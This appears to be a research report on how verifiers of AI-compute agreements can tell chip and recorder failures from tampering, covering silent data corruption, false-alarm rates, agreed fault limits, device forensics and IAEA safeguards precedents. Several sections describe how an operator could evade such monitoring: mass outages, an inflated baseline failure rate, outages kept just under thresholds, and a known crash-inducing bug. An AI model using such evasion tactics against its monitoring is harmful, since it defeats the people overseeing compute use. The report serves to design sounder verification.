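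Companies often don't need to know why a machine failed. ByteDance's system may remove a group of eight machines from a job when only one or two are likely to be faulty, because training can then resume sooner. That makes sense for a business, but under an agreement it would cast suspicion on six or seven healthy machines, and the operator couldn't repair any of the eight until someone had examined them.

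### Silent corruption and defective chips

A crash is easy to notice, but a chip can also return a wrong result without any error message. This is called silent data corruption, and it can spoil an honest rerun.

Silent data corruption has become routine. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Meta's finding that it stopped the Llama 3 training run six times, and Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models. The usual cause is a hidden defect in the chip. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), these defects typically corrupt results only under certain conditions, or after the hardware has been under stress for long enough.

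*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's estimate that about 5,000 defective chips per million get past the factory's tests, counted over the chips' lifetime. The industry expects 100 to 500 or fewer. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. When engineers checked the outputs of AI chips they knew were defective, the median chip gave one wrong output every 45 days of checking (916,000 per billion hours).

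In the example data center, that would mean about 20 silently corrupting chips. If nobody found and removed them, and each had the median rate, they would produce about 160 wrong results a year, compared with the earlier estimate of about five from cosmic rays. A verifier who attributed every unexplained mismatch to random bit flips would probably be wrong about the cause.

This also weakens the advice to rerun a failed check, which works well for errors caused by cosmic rays. A defective chip may pass the second time because its voltage, temperature and internal state vary between runs, so a single pass doesn't rule out a defect.

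Sending the chip to a laboratory may not help either. Google returns fewer than 10% of its defective chips to their makers for analysis, choosing those that seem most worth analyzing. Even so, the makers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of them, and another 7% were damaged in transit. Some of the 36% were probably healthy, since Google can't always tell which chip in a group has failed. Honest investigations therefore often end with "no trouble found", and inspectors shouldn't treat that result as a sign that the operator invented the fault. Tools in the data center also miss defects. NVIDIA's own diagnostic program caught only 70% of the silent corruption cases at ByteDance.

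Faults also cluster in a few machines. Meta recorded 37 interruptions from silent corruption or other numerical errors, and its engineers traced them all to seven servers, in some cases after several days of work. In Lablup's cluster, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times staff kept a server out of a training job, although some of those were precautions. Ordinary defects can therefore cause most of the alarms in a large fleet to come from a few machines. A verifier would see the same pattern if somebody had tampered with those machines.

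### Why most alarms would be false

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that repeated any training step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and only 6% of these repeats turned out to involve real hardware corruption. Google could tolerate so many false alarms because repeating a step takes little compute and nobody is accused of anything.

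The same thing happens whenever people look for something rare. Here is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers. Suppose an agreement covers 100,000 chips and somebody has tampered with 10 of them. A check catches 90% of tampering and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of honest chips. It will flag 9 of the 10 bad chips and about 100 of the 99,990 good ones:

share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

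The check wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest chips, but eleven out of twelve alarms are false. An inspector who accused the operator after every alarm would usually be wrong.

A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Both checks will flag about 8.1 of the 10 bad chips (90% of 90% of 10), but only one in a million honest chips, or about 0.1 chips in the whole fleet. About 99% of the chips that both checks flag are therefore bad.

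Independence is a strong assumption, however, because one innocent event, called a common-cause fault, can set off several alarms together. A dip in the power supply can restart a log recorder and trip a tamper sensor at once, and a bad firmware update can cause both a failed attestation and a gap in the log. Suppose 5% of the first check's false alarms have a cause that also trips the second. That adds 5 false double alarms to the original 0.1, and the share of double alarms that are real falls to about 61%.

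| What the verifier requires | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Two independent alarms | 8.1 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Two alarms, with 5% of false alarms sharing a cause | 8.1 | 5.1 | 61% |
| Three alarms, with the same shared cause tripping all of them | 7.3 | 5 | 59% |

The last row shows that a third alarm of the same kind makes things slightly worse, because it misses a little more tampering and doesn't address the shared cause. The parties would do better to choose checks with little in common, such as a seal without electronics and a network tap with its own power supply. They should also record voltage, temperature and firmware changes separately, so that an inspector can recognize a shared cause afterwards.

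An operator can also exploit common causes to hide tampering. If it cuts the power to a whole building, thousands of intact chips will raise alarms along with the few it has tampered with. Inspectors would have an obvious explanation for all the alarms and no time to check each chip. They should therefore inspect a random sample of the affected chips even when a large outage has a known cause.

### What a longer record adds

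A verifier can also wait. In the illustration, honest chips produce about 100 alarms per round of checks. Suppose each round takes a day. If the alarms are independent, the daily total will typically vary by 10, the square root of the average. If cheating adds 10 alarms a day, on different chips each time, a day with 110 alarms is only one standard deviation above normal, and about one honest day in six has at least that many.

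Over 30 days, the verifier expects 3,000 innocent alarms, give or take 55. Cheating adds 300:

excess in standard deviations = (10 × 30) ÷ √(100 × 30) ≈ 5.5

Chance alone would produce an excess that large less than once in ten million months, but only if the verifier knows the normal rate and the rate is stable. If the verifier estimated the rate from a single earlier month, that estimate has its own random error, and the excess is only 3.9 standard deviations. If instead innocent alarms come in groups of five because they share causes, the excess is only 2.4 standard deviations. And if a heat wave or a new driver raises the normal rate by 10%, it will produce the 300 extra alarms without any cheating.

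Even a clear excess of alarms doesn't show which ones were caused by tampering. Tampering would account for 300 of the 3,300 alarms that month, so each alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real, hardly higher than before. A longer record can justify a closer look at an operator, but rarely at a particular chip.

A chip that somebody has permanently tampered with would fail about 27 of 30 daily checks, while an untampered chip with only random errors would almost never fail three. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) proposes recording each chip's faults for maintenance, so that the operator can compare its fault rate with the fleet's and remove chips that are getting worse. It also notes that the checking hardware itself may be at fault. Repeated failures rule out bad luck, but the cause could still be tampering, a lasting defect,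 the wrong firmware or a broken checker.

### How to compute an agreed fault rate

An agreed fault rate is the number of unexplained faults per period that the parties accept in advance as normal. To set it, they would first have to define a fault, and the two A100 rows show why. They would then measure how often faults occur on hardware that no one has tampered with, and add a margin for chance variation.

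At the one-in-a-million rate assumed earlier, the example data center would average 7.3 unexplained failures a year, with more in some years. The parties could choose the lowest limit that an honest operator would exceed in less than 1% of years. That limit is 14 under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events.

A failure rate of one in a million is hard to measure. A trial with 1,000 chips over 100 nights would probably see no such failure, and seeing none would rule out only rates above about 30 in a million. To know the rate to within about 20%, the parties would need to see around 25 failures. With 20,000 chips, that would take more than three years, by which time the operator might have replaced the chips. Pooling results from many sites would be faster, provided that the sites use the same hardware and firmware.

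The operator also has a reason to raise the failure rate measured in the trial. It could supply worn boards, let the rooms get hot, put off maintenance or break a few devices on purpose. If this doubled the measured rate, the same 1% rule would give a limit of 24. The operator could then run its equipment properly and use the extra failures the limit allows to hide cheating.

| Extra failures a year from cheating | Chance of exceeding the limit of 14 | Chance of exceeding the inflated limit of 24 |
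|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | Under 0.01% |
| 3 | 10% | Under 0.01% |
| 10 | 74% | 5% |

The verifier can make it harder for the operator to inflate the failure rate by picking the trial chips at random and comparing the results with those of other operators. These steps offer less protection if every government involved wants a generous limit. The rate also needs to be measured again after each change of hardware or firmware, as the changing causes of failure at Meta suggest, and each new measurement gives the operator another chance to inflate it.

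A patient operator could cheat without inflating the failure limit. If the limit were set honestly at 14 failures a year, an operator that added three a year would exceed it about one year in ten. Counting failures over four years would raise the chance of detection to roughly 40%, but the cheating would have gone on for those four years.

Whether this matters depends on how much computing a failure can hide. Seven failed checks a year are harmless if each leaves one chip unaccounted for overnight, but serious if each covers a thousand chips for a month. The parties should therefore limit the computing time that goes unaccounted for as well as the number of incidents. They would also need to agree that the failure rate they set covers only accidents, that the operator must still report every fault, and, separately, what happens when an operator exceeds the rate.

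### Patterns that look deliberate

The total number of failures doesn't show where or when they occurred. Random accidents should be spread fairly evenly, so a verifier would look for failures that share a production batch, a firmware version, a site, a time or a type of work. Any of these patterns could be a sign of tampering, but innocent causes produce them at least as often.

| Failures concentrate in | Why it looks deliberate | Innocent explanation | A test that could help |
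|---|---|---|---|
| One production batch | Somebody planted a backdoor at the factory | The batch has a manufacturing defect | See whether the batch also fails at other operators' sites |
| One firmware version | Somebody altered the update | The update has a bug | Load the same version on chips that the verifier holds |
| One site | Local staff are interfering | Heat, poor power or a bad network | Move some chips to another site and see if the fault goes with them |
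| The days before inspections | The operator is hiding evidence | Staff do maintenance and extra tests before a visit | Compare announced inspections with surprise ones |
| The most valuable workloads | The operator is hiding a forbidden job | Demanding work brings out weak chips | Run an approved job that is just as demanding on the same chips |

There is little published evidence on how failure rates vary between production batches, because none of the fleet studies breaks down its failures by batch. The closest evidence is Google's comparison of 11 computing platforms, in which the number of silently corrupting chips ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. Mitra and colleagues warn that some platforms had been in use longer and that testing had improved. Still, the sixfold range suggests that a verifier should expect large differences between groups of chips even without tampering, and should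 not treat a new batch as suspicious just because its failure rate exceeds the fleet-wide average.

At Meta, for example, storage drives shared a firmware bug that made them stop accepting new data, causing failures on otherwise healthy servers. If a log recorder had used the same drives, its logs would also have stopped at many sites within a short time, but only on machines with that firmware version. An investigator unaware of the bug could easily have suspected a coordinated attack.

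It is well documented that failure rates can vary with site and workload for innocent reasons. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes intermittent faults that recur when temperature, workload or power changes, and all three differ between buildings. *LLM-PRISM* adds that training stresses chips enough to expose defects that factory stress tests would probably miss. On Delta, staff saw that errors in the A100's troublesome processor correlated closely with heavy machine-learning tests. So even if recorders fail mostly during the largest training runs, when a cheat would want them to fail, the verifier can't conclude much until it has seen the same chips doing equally demanding authorized work.

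Clustering of failures before inspections is probably the most informative of the five patterns, since cosmic rays and weak transistors don't follow an inspection schedule. But an honest operator that tested everything before a visit would also find faults then. Google, for example, found 29% of the defective machines on one platform by running tests on them after installation. Surprise inspections rule out this explanation, because honest staff can't prepare for a visit they don't expect.

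A verifier that watches many sites should also expect to see some suspicious patterns by chance. Suppose a site has four inspections and 12 unexplained gaps in a year, and four of the gaps fall within a week before an inspection. Chance would put about one there, and only 1% of honest sites would have four or more. A verifier that watches 100 such sites should therefore expect to find about one such case even if every site is honest, and more if it also searches for patterns by batch, firmware and workload. It should decide which patterns to test before it looks at the data, and then check whether a suspicious pattern continues in the following year.

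### Ships that switch off their tracking signals

Researchers have already tried to distinguish deliberate shutoffs from lost signals on fishing vessels. Many of these vessels carry a transponder for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their position so that ships can avoid collisions. A captain who wants to fish illegally can switch it off. But signals also disappear when the airwaves are crowded or no satellite is overhead, so a gap in the record, like a gap in a chip's log, could be deliberate or accidental.

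Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, used more than 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent from 2017 to 2019. They first discarded gaps in these messages that technical problems could easily explain. They left out waters within 50 nautical miles of shore, where signals interfere with each other and tracking passes from land receivers to satellites, and areas where satellites typically picked up ten or fewer positions per ship per day. They also ignored gaps shorter than 12 hours, because satellite coverage varies too much over such periods.

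They then counted each remaining gap as deliberate if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the ship in the 12 hours before it. In these cases, the transponder had evidently been working in a place with good reception before its signal disappeared for half a day or more.

The researchers chose the threshold and tested the rule using a labeled set of deliberate disabling events built from another satellite company's data. The rule wrongly flagged 3.72% of the innocent gaps, and 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. In the full data, it flagged 55,368 gaps from 5,269 vessels, and these gaps hid up to 6% of the fleet's activity in those waters.

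Welch and colleagues scored the candidate rules in a way that penalized false accusations more than missed cases, and the best rule scored 0.739. If that score and the 86% describe the same test, the rule found only about half of the deliberate gaps, and roughly a third of all the gaps in the test set were deliberate. The rule would be less reliable where deliberate gaps are rarer. If only one gap in 100 were deliberate, and the share may be even lower for AI chips, only about 11% of the gaps it flagged as deliberate would be.

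The study also shows that a deliberate gap doesn't prove a violation. Welch and colleagues compared where ships went silent with where ships fished. Silence was common near refrigerated cargo ships, which can take on illegal catches at sea, and near the limits of other countries' waters. But tuna boats also went silent where pirates were active. Off Alaska, American trawlers went silent even though a second system, which they can't legally switch off, kept reporting their position to the authorities. The trawlers were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. The researchers could not confirm which gaps were illegal.

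Two cases had better evidence. The *Oyang 77* switched off its transponder nine times next to Argentine waters before the coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing there illegally. Another vessel switched off its main transponder but left on a separate one attached to its fishing gear. The second transponder's signal showed the vessel meeting a cargo ship, and its government confirmed that it had transferred its catch, which both ships had permission to do. An AI company might likewise disconnect a recorder on purpose, to protect a trade secret or stop a suspected hacker, without exceeding any limit on computing.

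Much of the method would carry over to chips, including removing gaps with ordinary explanations early and using a second receiver to check the rule. The test for a healthy signal before the gap would not work as well, because most chips that break also work normally until they stop. Lablup searched 751 measurements for warning signs before ten GPU failures and found none that was reliable across different types of failure. On Delta's A100s, 99% of the errors in the troublesome processor came without any earlier error.

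The captains in the study also had no reason to avoid gaps of more than 12 hours, because nobody had yet published the rule. An operator under an agreement would know the rules, having helped negotiate them, and could keep every outage just below the threshold.

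## Building and examining devices so that the cause can be found

Failure statistics can show that an operator has too many unexplained faults, but they rarely show what happened to a particular device. To find out, someone has to examine the device, and designers can make that much easier by planning for it.

### Instruments that fail separately

A separate power meter on the rack could show whether its chips were working while the usage recorder was silent from 2:10 to 2:40. If the whole rack lost power for that half hour, the chips can't have done any work, and it hardly matters whether the outage was deliberate. If the rack drew full power throughout, the chips were working without being recorded.

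Petrie and Aarne list five things a monitor could measure: a chip's memory, its instructions, its network traffic, its built-in performance counters and its power use. Power readings are hard to fake without physically modifying the hardware, so Petrie and Aarne suggest using them to check the other measurements. This check is much less useful if the instruments share a cable, a maker or a power supply. The verifier also needs some control over the power meter, since an operator with sole control could make it show anything.

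The recorder should also log its own voltage, temperature and memory errors, and the reason for each restart. A supply voltage that had become unsteady over several days would suggest a failing part, while a clean drop to zero would suggest a pulled plug or a blown fuse. The log has to survive both a loss of power and any tamper response, and the recorder should commit to it by sending out a hash every minute.

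More instruments also give both sides more places to hide something. Baker and colleagues warn that network taps and sensors could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest that operators physically limit what each device can send.

### Voting among three processors

Petrie and Aarne propose having a small processor monitor each AI chip. One of their ideas is to use three processors from different makers, run the same instructions on all of them, and compare the results. With only two processors, a disagreement would show that one was wrong but not which. With three, the one that disagrees is probably at fault, and the device can act on the majority result in the meantime. This would not catch a bug in software that all three share, because they would all give the same wrong answer.

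Petrie and Aarne acknowledge in a footnote that using several makers, as they propose, may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the chip. How serious this is depends on the voting rule. Suppose each processor independently has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable flaw.

| Rule | Chance that somebody can wrongly stop the chip | Chance that somebody can wrongly keep it running |
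|---|---|---|
| One processor decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three can stop the chip | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must agree to stop it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to stop it | 0.1% | 27% |

Majority voting is safer than a single processor in both columns. But the objection is right if one processor can stop the chip without winning a vote, for example by shorting a power line that all three share. The risk of sabotage is then 27% under any voting rule.

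Using three processors per chip instead of one also triples the number of processor failures. If each processor fails once a century on average, the example data center would have 600 failures a year instead of 200. In most cases the two working processors would outvote the failed one and work would continue, but someone would still have to explain the failure.

### One recorder, from the rack to the laboratory

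Suppose the silent recorder starts working again at 2:40, and its firmware no longer matches the approved value. Restarting it would erase its working memory and might clear the fault, but leaving it running is also risky because malicious code could delete its own traces. A reasonable compromise is to disconnect it from the network, keep the power on and copy its memory while both sides watch.

The recorder then goes into a container with a seal from each side, and everyone who handles it signs for it. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (2019), gives a rule from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory: inspectors should treat equipment as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, even if it is an ordinary commercial product. By that rule, if the operator spends an hour alone with the recorder, the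 verifier can no longer assume it is in its original state.

Examiners also need to know that they have the right recorder. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya wants the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to commit cryptographically to its list of the identifiers burnt into its chips. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* describes a fuller record, from raw wafer to finished device, that would help in investigating anomalies. A matching identifier makes a simple swap unlikely, but it doesn't show whether somebody has opened the case.

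Meanwhile, staff install a sealed spare, chosen at random from a stock that both sides guard. The operator can go back to work, so it has less reason to rush the examination. If the spare fails too, the cause is probably in the rack, perhaps a bad cable or something somebody attached. If the spare works, the old recorder is the more likely source, although an intermittent fault in the rack may not have come back yet.

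The examiners next read the recorder's log of its own condition and check it against the hashes the recorder sent before 2:10. If they match, nobody has changed the earlier entries. Later entries are less reliable, because anyone who altered the firmware could also have altered what it logged. A burst of memory errors just before the gap would be evidence of a hardware fault, especially if the same memory fails again on a test bench.

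The examiners then try to reproduce the fault under the same temperature, voltage and traffic. If the recorder crashes again, the fault is real, though somebody may have planted it. If it doesn't, they have learned very little, as Google found when it returned chips to their makers.

Brotz describes two ways to compare a suspect device with a trusted reference. One is an exact comparison, in which examiners check the firmware bit by bit against a "golden copy" that both sides have accepted. They should read the memory directly with their own equipment, because altered firmware could report the approved hash. A few flipped bits would suggest corruption, while a working block of new code would mean that somebody wrote it, although it might be a legitimate update installed by mistake.

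When no golden copy exists, examiners can do a functional comparison, checking that the device does everything it should and nothing else. Brotz accepts that a match will probably leave some doubt. To measure the method's error rates, Brotz would test it on sound designs and on deliberately modified ones. One organization could prepare the samples and another examine them blind.

The examiners should also run their tests on sealed reference recorders from the same batch. If these have the same fault, the operator's technicians probably didn't cause it, though somebody at the factory might have.

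A microscope or an X-ray of the whole device can reveal a drill hole, a replaced part or an extra wire, but it can't rule out tampering with the circuits inside the chips. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that X-ray methods either lack the necessary resolution or need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator.

### What cutting a chip open can show

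To see the circuits in detail, a laboratory usually has to remove layers of the chip and photograph what remains with an electron microscope. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) reports a test of this method on four chips with feature sizes from 28 to 90 nanometers. The researchers couldn't alter the finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files and looked for places where the chips and the files no longer matched.

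The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip. They also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million. Cells are the small blocks that carry out logical operations.

At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a monitoring chip with 300,000 cells would produce about 100 false alarms, few enough for people to check by eye. A chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000, and leading AI chips also have features much smaller than 28 nanometers. This is a good reason to put the monitoring functions in a small, separate chip made with older technology.

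Dorschel and colleagues later reanalyzed the same images with a better method that found every change. But all four chips contained pairs of cells that look alike in the images despite doing different things. An attacker who exchanged only such cells would leave no visible change, so the images can't prove that a chip is free of tampering. More sensitive imaging might distinguish some of the pairs, at considerable cost. The researchers recommend that designers of high-security chips avoid these cells, which would not make the chips much larger or slower.

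If the examiners found an exchanged cell, they would also learn roughly when the tampering happened. Nobody can exchange cells in a finished chip, so the change must date from manufacturing or earlier. Other chips made from the same masks (the stencils that print the circuits) should have it too, and the examiners could cut open a second one to check. The operator's technicians would then be unlikely suspects, but the operator's government might still be a plausible one if the factory was on its territory.

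If an examination destroys the chip, nobody else can re-examine it to check the conclusion. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a thread on the forum of the research group Flashbots, discusses this problem. One suggestion is to stop halfway and keep the rest of the chip as evidence, if it can still be shown which chip it came from. Otherwise, the contributors warn, there must be another safeguard against false claims by examiners.

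### Who examines the device

The operator will worry that the examination could expose its secrets, since a recorder may hold fragments of traffic and an AI chip may hold part of a model. The verifier will worry that the operator staged the result by swapping the recorder beforehand or planting a convincing defect. The maker knows the device best, but admitting a defect would hurt its reputation, and some government can pressure it. China, for example, would be very unlikely to accept NVIDIA as the neutral expert in a dispute with the United States.

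In a joint team, each side watches every step and uses its own instruments, which makes the result hard to fake. But the verifier's experts may learn how to defeat the device, and the two sides may still disagree about what they saw. Both sides also have to trust the instruments. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a method for identifying nuclear warheads, but leaves the two sides to negotiate how to validate the equipment before and after each measurement.

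A neutral laboratory could examine secret material and report only the findings both sides had agreed to release. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral authorities to verify how chips are made, and ways to share data without exposing companies' secrets. A neutral laboratory would need the maker's design files to repeat the Bochum comparison. It would also have to be in some country, and both governments would have good reason to try to infiltrate it.

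Sports authorities divide an athlete's sample in two so that a second analysis can check the first. A chip can't be divided this way, so the parties can divide a batch of recorders instead. Each side examines some of them, and the rest stay sealed in case the results differ. This works for a manufacturing defect, a bad firmware release or a backdoor planted at the factory. It doesn't help if somebody altered a single recorder, because the others would all be sound.

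For a single altered unit, the parties could share the images instead. The Bochum team published its images and design files, which let Dorschel and colleagues find the look-alike cells. Both sides would have to attend the imaging to be sure the images showed the right chip.

Combining a joint team with a neutral laboratory seems most workable. The team could remove and seal the recorder and do the tests that expose no secrets, and the laboratory could do the remaining tests with observers from both sides.

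### Why nobody can prove that a device is clean

Nuclear researchers have worked on a similar problem since the early 1990s. To confirm that a warhead is genuine before its owner dismantles it, inspectors could measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about its design. Researchers have therefore built information barriers, devices that analyze the measurement internally and show only "pass" or "fail".

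*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that after thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated a viable device for taking such measurements. The host has to be willing to let the device measure a secret object, and the inspector has to be confident in the result, which may require access to the device afterwards. No system had met both conditions. The suspect recorder poses the same difficulty, because operators will be least willing to hand over a device that has been exposed to their secrets.

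Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Testing can't prove it, because a hidden function might respond to only one 128-bit code, and trying a billion codes a second for a century would cover about one part in 10^20 of the possibilities. Imaging can also miss flaws, and Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single technique gives enough protection. An examination can therefore prove that a device has a flaw, but not that it has none.

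One response is to use electronics so simple that they leave little room to hide anything. Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has only about 4,200 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped them all. It is also implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted a flaw in it to defeat future warhead inspections. The prototype could detect subtle differences in radiation within two to three minutes. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a design that uses about 500 analog parts, such as resistors and capacitors, and no digital electronics.

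These devices are far too slow to record AI traffic. One 100-gigabit network link carries 12.5 billion bytes a second, or 12,500 bytes per tick of the Apple's clock.

### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya's working paper and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, both from 2026, propose that each side trust only its own devices and check the other's through optical splitters like the one on the network tap. The two sides would then not need to find a processor they both trust.

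The verifier's hashing device might hide a message to the verifier in the exact timing of its output. To prevent this, the output passes through the operator's device, which sends the hashes on at times the verifier's device can't influence. The verifier doesn't trust the operator's device, so a splitter after it lets the verifier confirm that the hashes are unchanged. Where the system needs random numbers, the verifier and the operator each commit to a number before either reveals one, and the system combines the two so that neither side can control the result.

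Rerunning an AI job takes a fast chip that is too complex for the verifier to inspect. Cankaya would let the verifier use such a chip but withhold from it the answer that the operator reported, so that a compromised chip can't forge a match. A much simpler device, which the verifier trusts, then compares the chip's answer with the operator's.

Both sides would still have to inspect the splitters and other optical parts, but these contain no logic that could run hidden instructions. Cankaya wants them to be easy to replace, so that either side can send one to a laboratory at short notice.

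This arrangement would make faults much easier to locate. If the hashes are correct when they leave the verifier's device and wrong when they leave the operator's, the examiners need to look only at the operator's device and the fibers and splitters around it. They still have to find out why the hashes changed.

So far the system is mainly a design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, and says the design still needs testing. It also assumes that data can leave the site only through the monitored cables, so somebody has to guard the building. Each side also still needs chips that it trusts. Cankaya notes that securing a supply chain well enough for even one country's security agencies takes years.

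### Real defects that somebody used

Suppose the examination of the recorder goes as well as possible. The examiners discover that a rare pattern of traffic makes the recorder crash and corrupts its firmware. They reproduce the crash and find the same bug in every reference unit. They can now explain both the gap and the failed check without assuming that anyone opened or reprogrammed the recorder.

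But an engineer at the site might have found the bug a year earlier and sent that pattern whenever the company wanted half an hour without a record. The recorder would look the same either way, so any evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as saved traffic showing which machine sent the pattern, or old emails about earlier crashes. If the pattern came from customers at random times, it was probably an accident. If it came from one internal machine at the start of every large job, the verifier should be very suspicious, although the software that starts large jobs might produce the pattern by itself.

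Fixing the bug would at least prevent the operator from using the same excuse again.

Other defects leave the same uncertainty. An operator can let a room overheat until the weakest recorders fail, and the laboratory will find genuine heat damage. A maker can leave a bug in its firmware on purpose, and the bug may look like an ordinary programming mistake. A third country may have planted a flaw that the operator later discovered and used. The laboratory might then trace the flaw to the third country and clear the operator.

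## Broken seals, missing footage and silent stations in nuclear monitoring

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with broken seals and failed cameras for decades, and they can't always find the cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has procedures that work fairly well even when the cause is unknown, mainly because inspectors can measure what is behind a broken seal. Inspectors couldn't do this in two later disputes, over a workshop in Iran and a group of radiation detectors in Russia.

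### A duty to report that doesn't depend on the cause

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have to accept inspections. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard terms. Paragraph 68 requires a country to send the agency a special report "without delay" if it may have lost more nuclear material than an agreed limit, or if containment (the walls, containers and other structures that keep material in place) changes unexpectedly in a way that makes unauthorized removal possible.

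The IAEA text doesn't make the second duty depend on why the containment changed. The country must report a torn container whether a forklift driver hit it by accident or a thief cut it open, because material could have left either way. It must also supply more detail if the agency asks. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *§ 75.36 Special reports* passes the duty on to companies and other holders of material under IAEA safeguards, who must telephone the NRC immediately.

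The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary applies the same approach to seals and cameras. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the agency should be told by the fastest available means if one of these measures has failed or may have to be interrupted. Examples include seals broken by mistake or in an emergency, so a site can cut a seal to fight a fire and report it.

Inspectors then have to classify what they find. The IAEA's 2001 glossary described three results. A result was "acceptable" if the device had worked as specified, its data agreed with the operator's declarations and there was no evidence of tampering. A broken seal or an interruption in the lighting that a camera needed gave a "not acceptable" result, which inspectors had to follow up. "Inconclusive" had a narrower meaning than the word suggests, and the glossary's example was a normal activity that the operator had declared in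 advance, such as planned work that blocked a camera's view.

None of these labels shows who or what caused a failure. A power cut and a saboteur who switches off the lights both lead to a result of "not acceptable", because the camera surveillance fails either way. The 2022 edition's chapter on seals and cameras no longer defines the three results, but it keeps the principle that an anomaly doesn't necessarily mean anyone has removed material.

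It is hard to say how often seals and cameras fail by accident. The IAEA reports that inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021, but it doesn't appear to publish how many of them were broken. If one in a thousand broke by accident, inspectors would find about 28 a year. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the agency's standard practice is to service monitoring equipment at least every three months if it doesn't regularly transmit data to headquarters. This limit indicates how long the agency is prepared to rely on such equipment without checking it, though it isn't a failure rate.

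Equipment that does transmit can also send data about its own condition. The agency calls this state-of-health data and uses it to detect malfunctions or tampering early enough to respond. Nothing in the glossary implies that this data is always enough to distinguish the two.

### Measuring the material again

Seals and cameras save inspectors work. If the seal on a storeroom is intact, inspectors don't have to measure everything inside again. INFCIRC/153 treats accounting for the material as the basic safeguard and seals and cameras as a supplement, and the glossary states that inspectors ultimately resolve an anomaly by verifying the material. When a seal fails, they go back to measuring what is inside.

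They compare what they find with what the records predict:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − stock measured now

Suppose a store's records show that it opened the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, received 200 kg and shipped 300 kg. It should now hold 900 kg. Inspectors find a broken seal, measure the contents and get 899.2 kg, with a margin of error of 1.5 kg either way. The missing 0.8 kg is within that margin, so the measurement gives no evidence of theft. Theft is still possible, though, since up to 2.3 kg could be gone. This is why INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount missing.

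Inspectors can often take these measurements without opening anything, by recording the gamma rays or neutrons the material gives off. For used reactor fuel in a storage pool, they can look for the blue glow its radiation causes in the water.

The result shows whether the material is still there. It doesn't show who broke the seal, but inspectors can usually leave that question open because the agreement is about the material. An operator could still have taken the material away and brought it back. The glossary describes a form of this called borrowing, in which one facility lends material to another so that inspectors count it twice. To counter this, the agency inspects both facilities at the same time, or nearly so.

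When material is very hard to remeasure, the agency tries to avoid having to do so. It covers each plausible route for removing the material with two independent devices that can't fail or be defeated in the same way, such as a seal and a camera. If each device has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. But under the 2001 definitions, a result was acceptable only if both devices worked, so using two roughly doubles the chance of having to follow up, from 1% to 2%. The agency accepts more false alarms in exchange for a much smaller chance of losing track of the material altogether.

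If the information the agency has, including the country's explanations, is still not adequate for it to do its job, it can hold a special inspection after consulting the country. This may mean extra visits or access to places that inspectors don't normally see. The agency doesn't have to prove bad faith first.

### The missing recording at Karaj

The workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors had no uranium to measure there, so they relied on four cameras they had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries.

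The United States left that deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted. Under a temporary arrangement, the cameras kept recording, but Iran kept the only copy of the recordings. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) explains that the agency was to receive them only once the parties had restored the deal.

On June 23, 2021, an apparent sabotage attack hit the workshop, and Iran blamed Israel. Bloomberg (2021) reported that satellite images later showed parts of the roof missing. Iran removed all four cameras.

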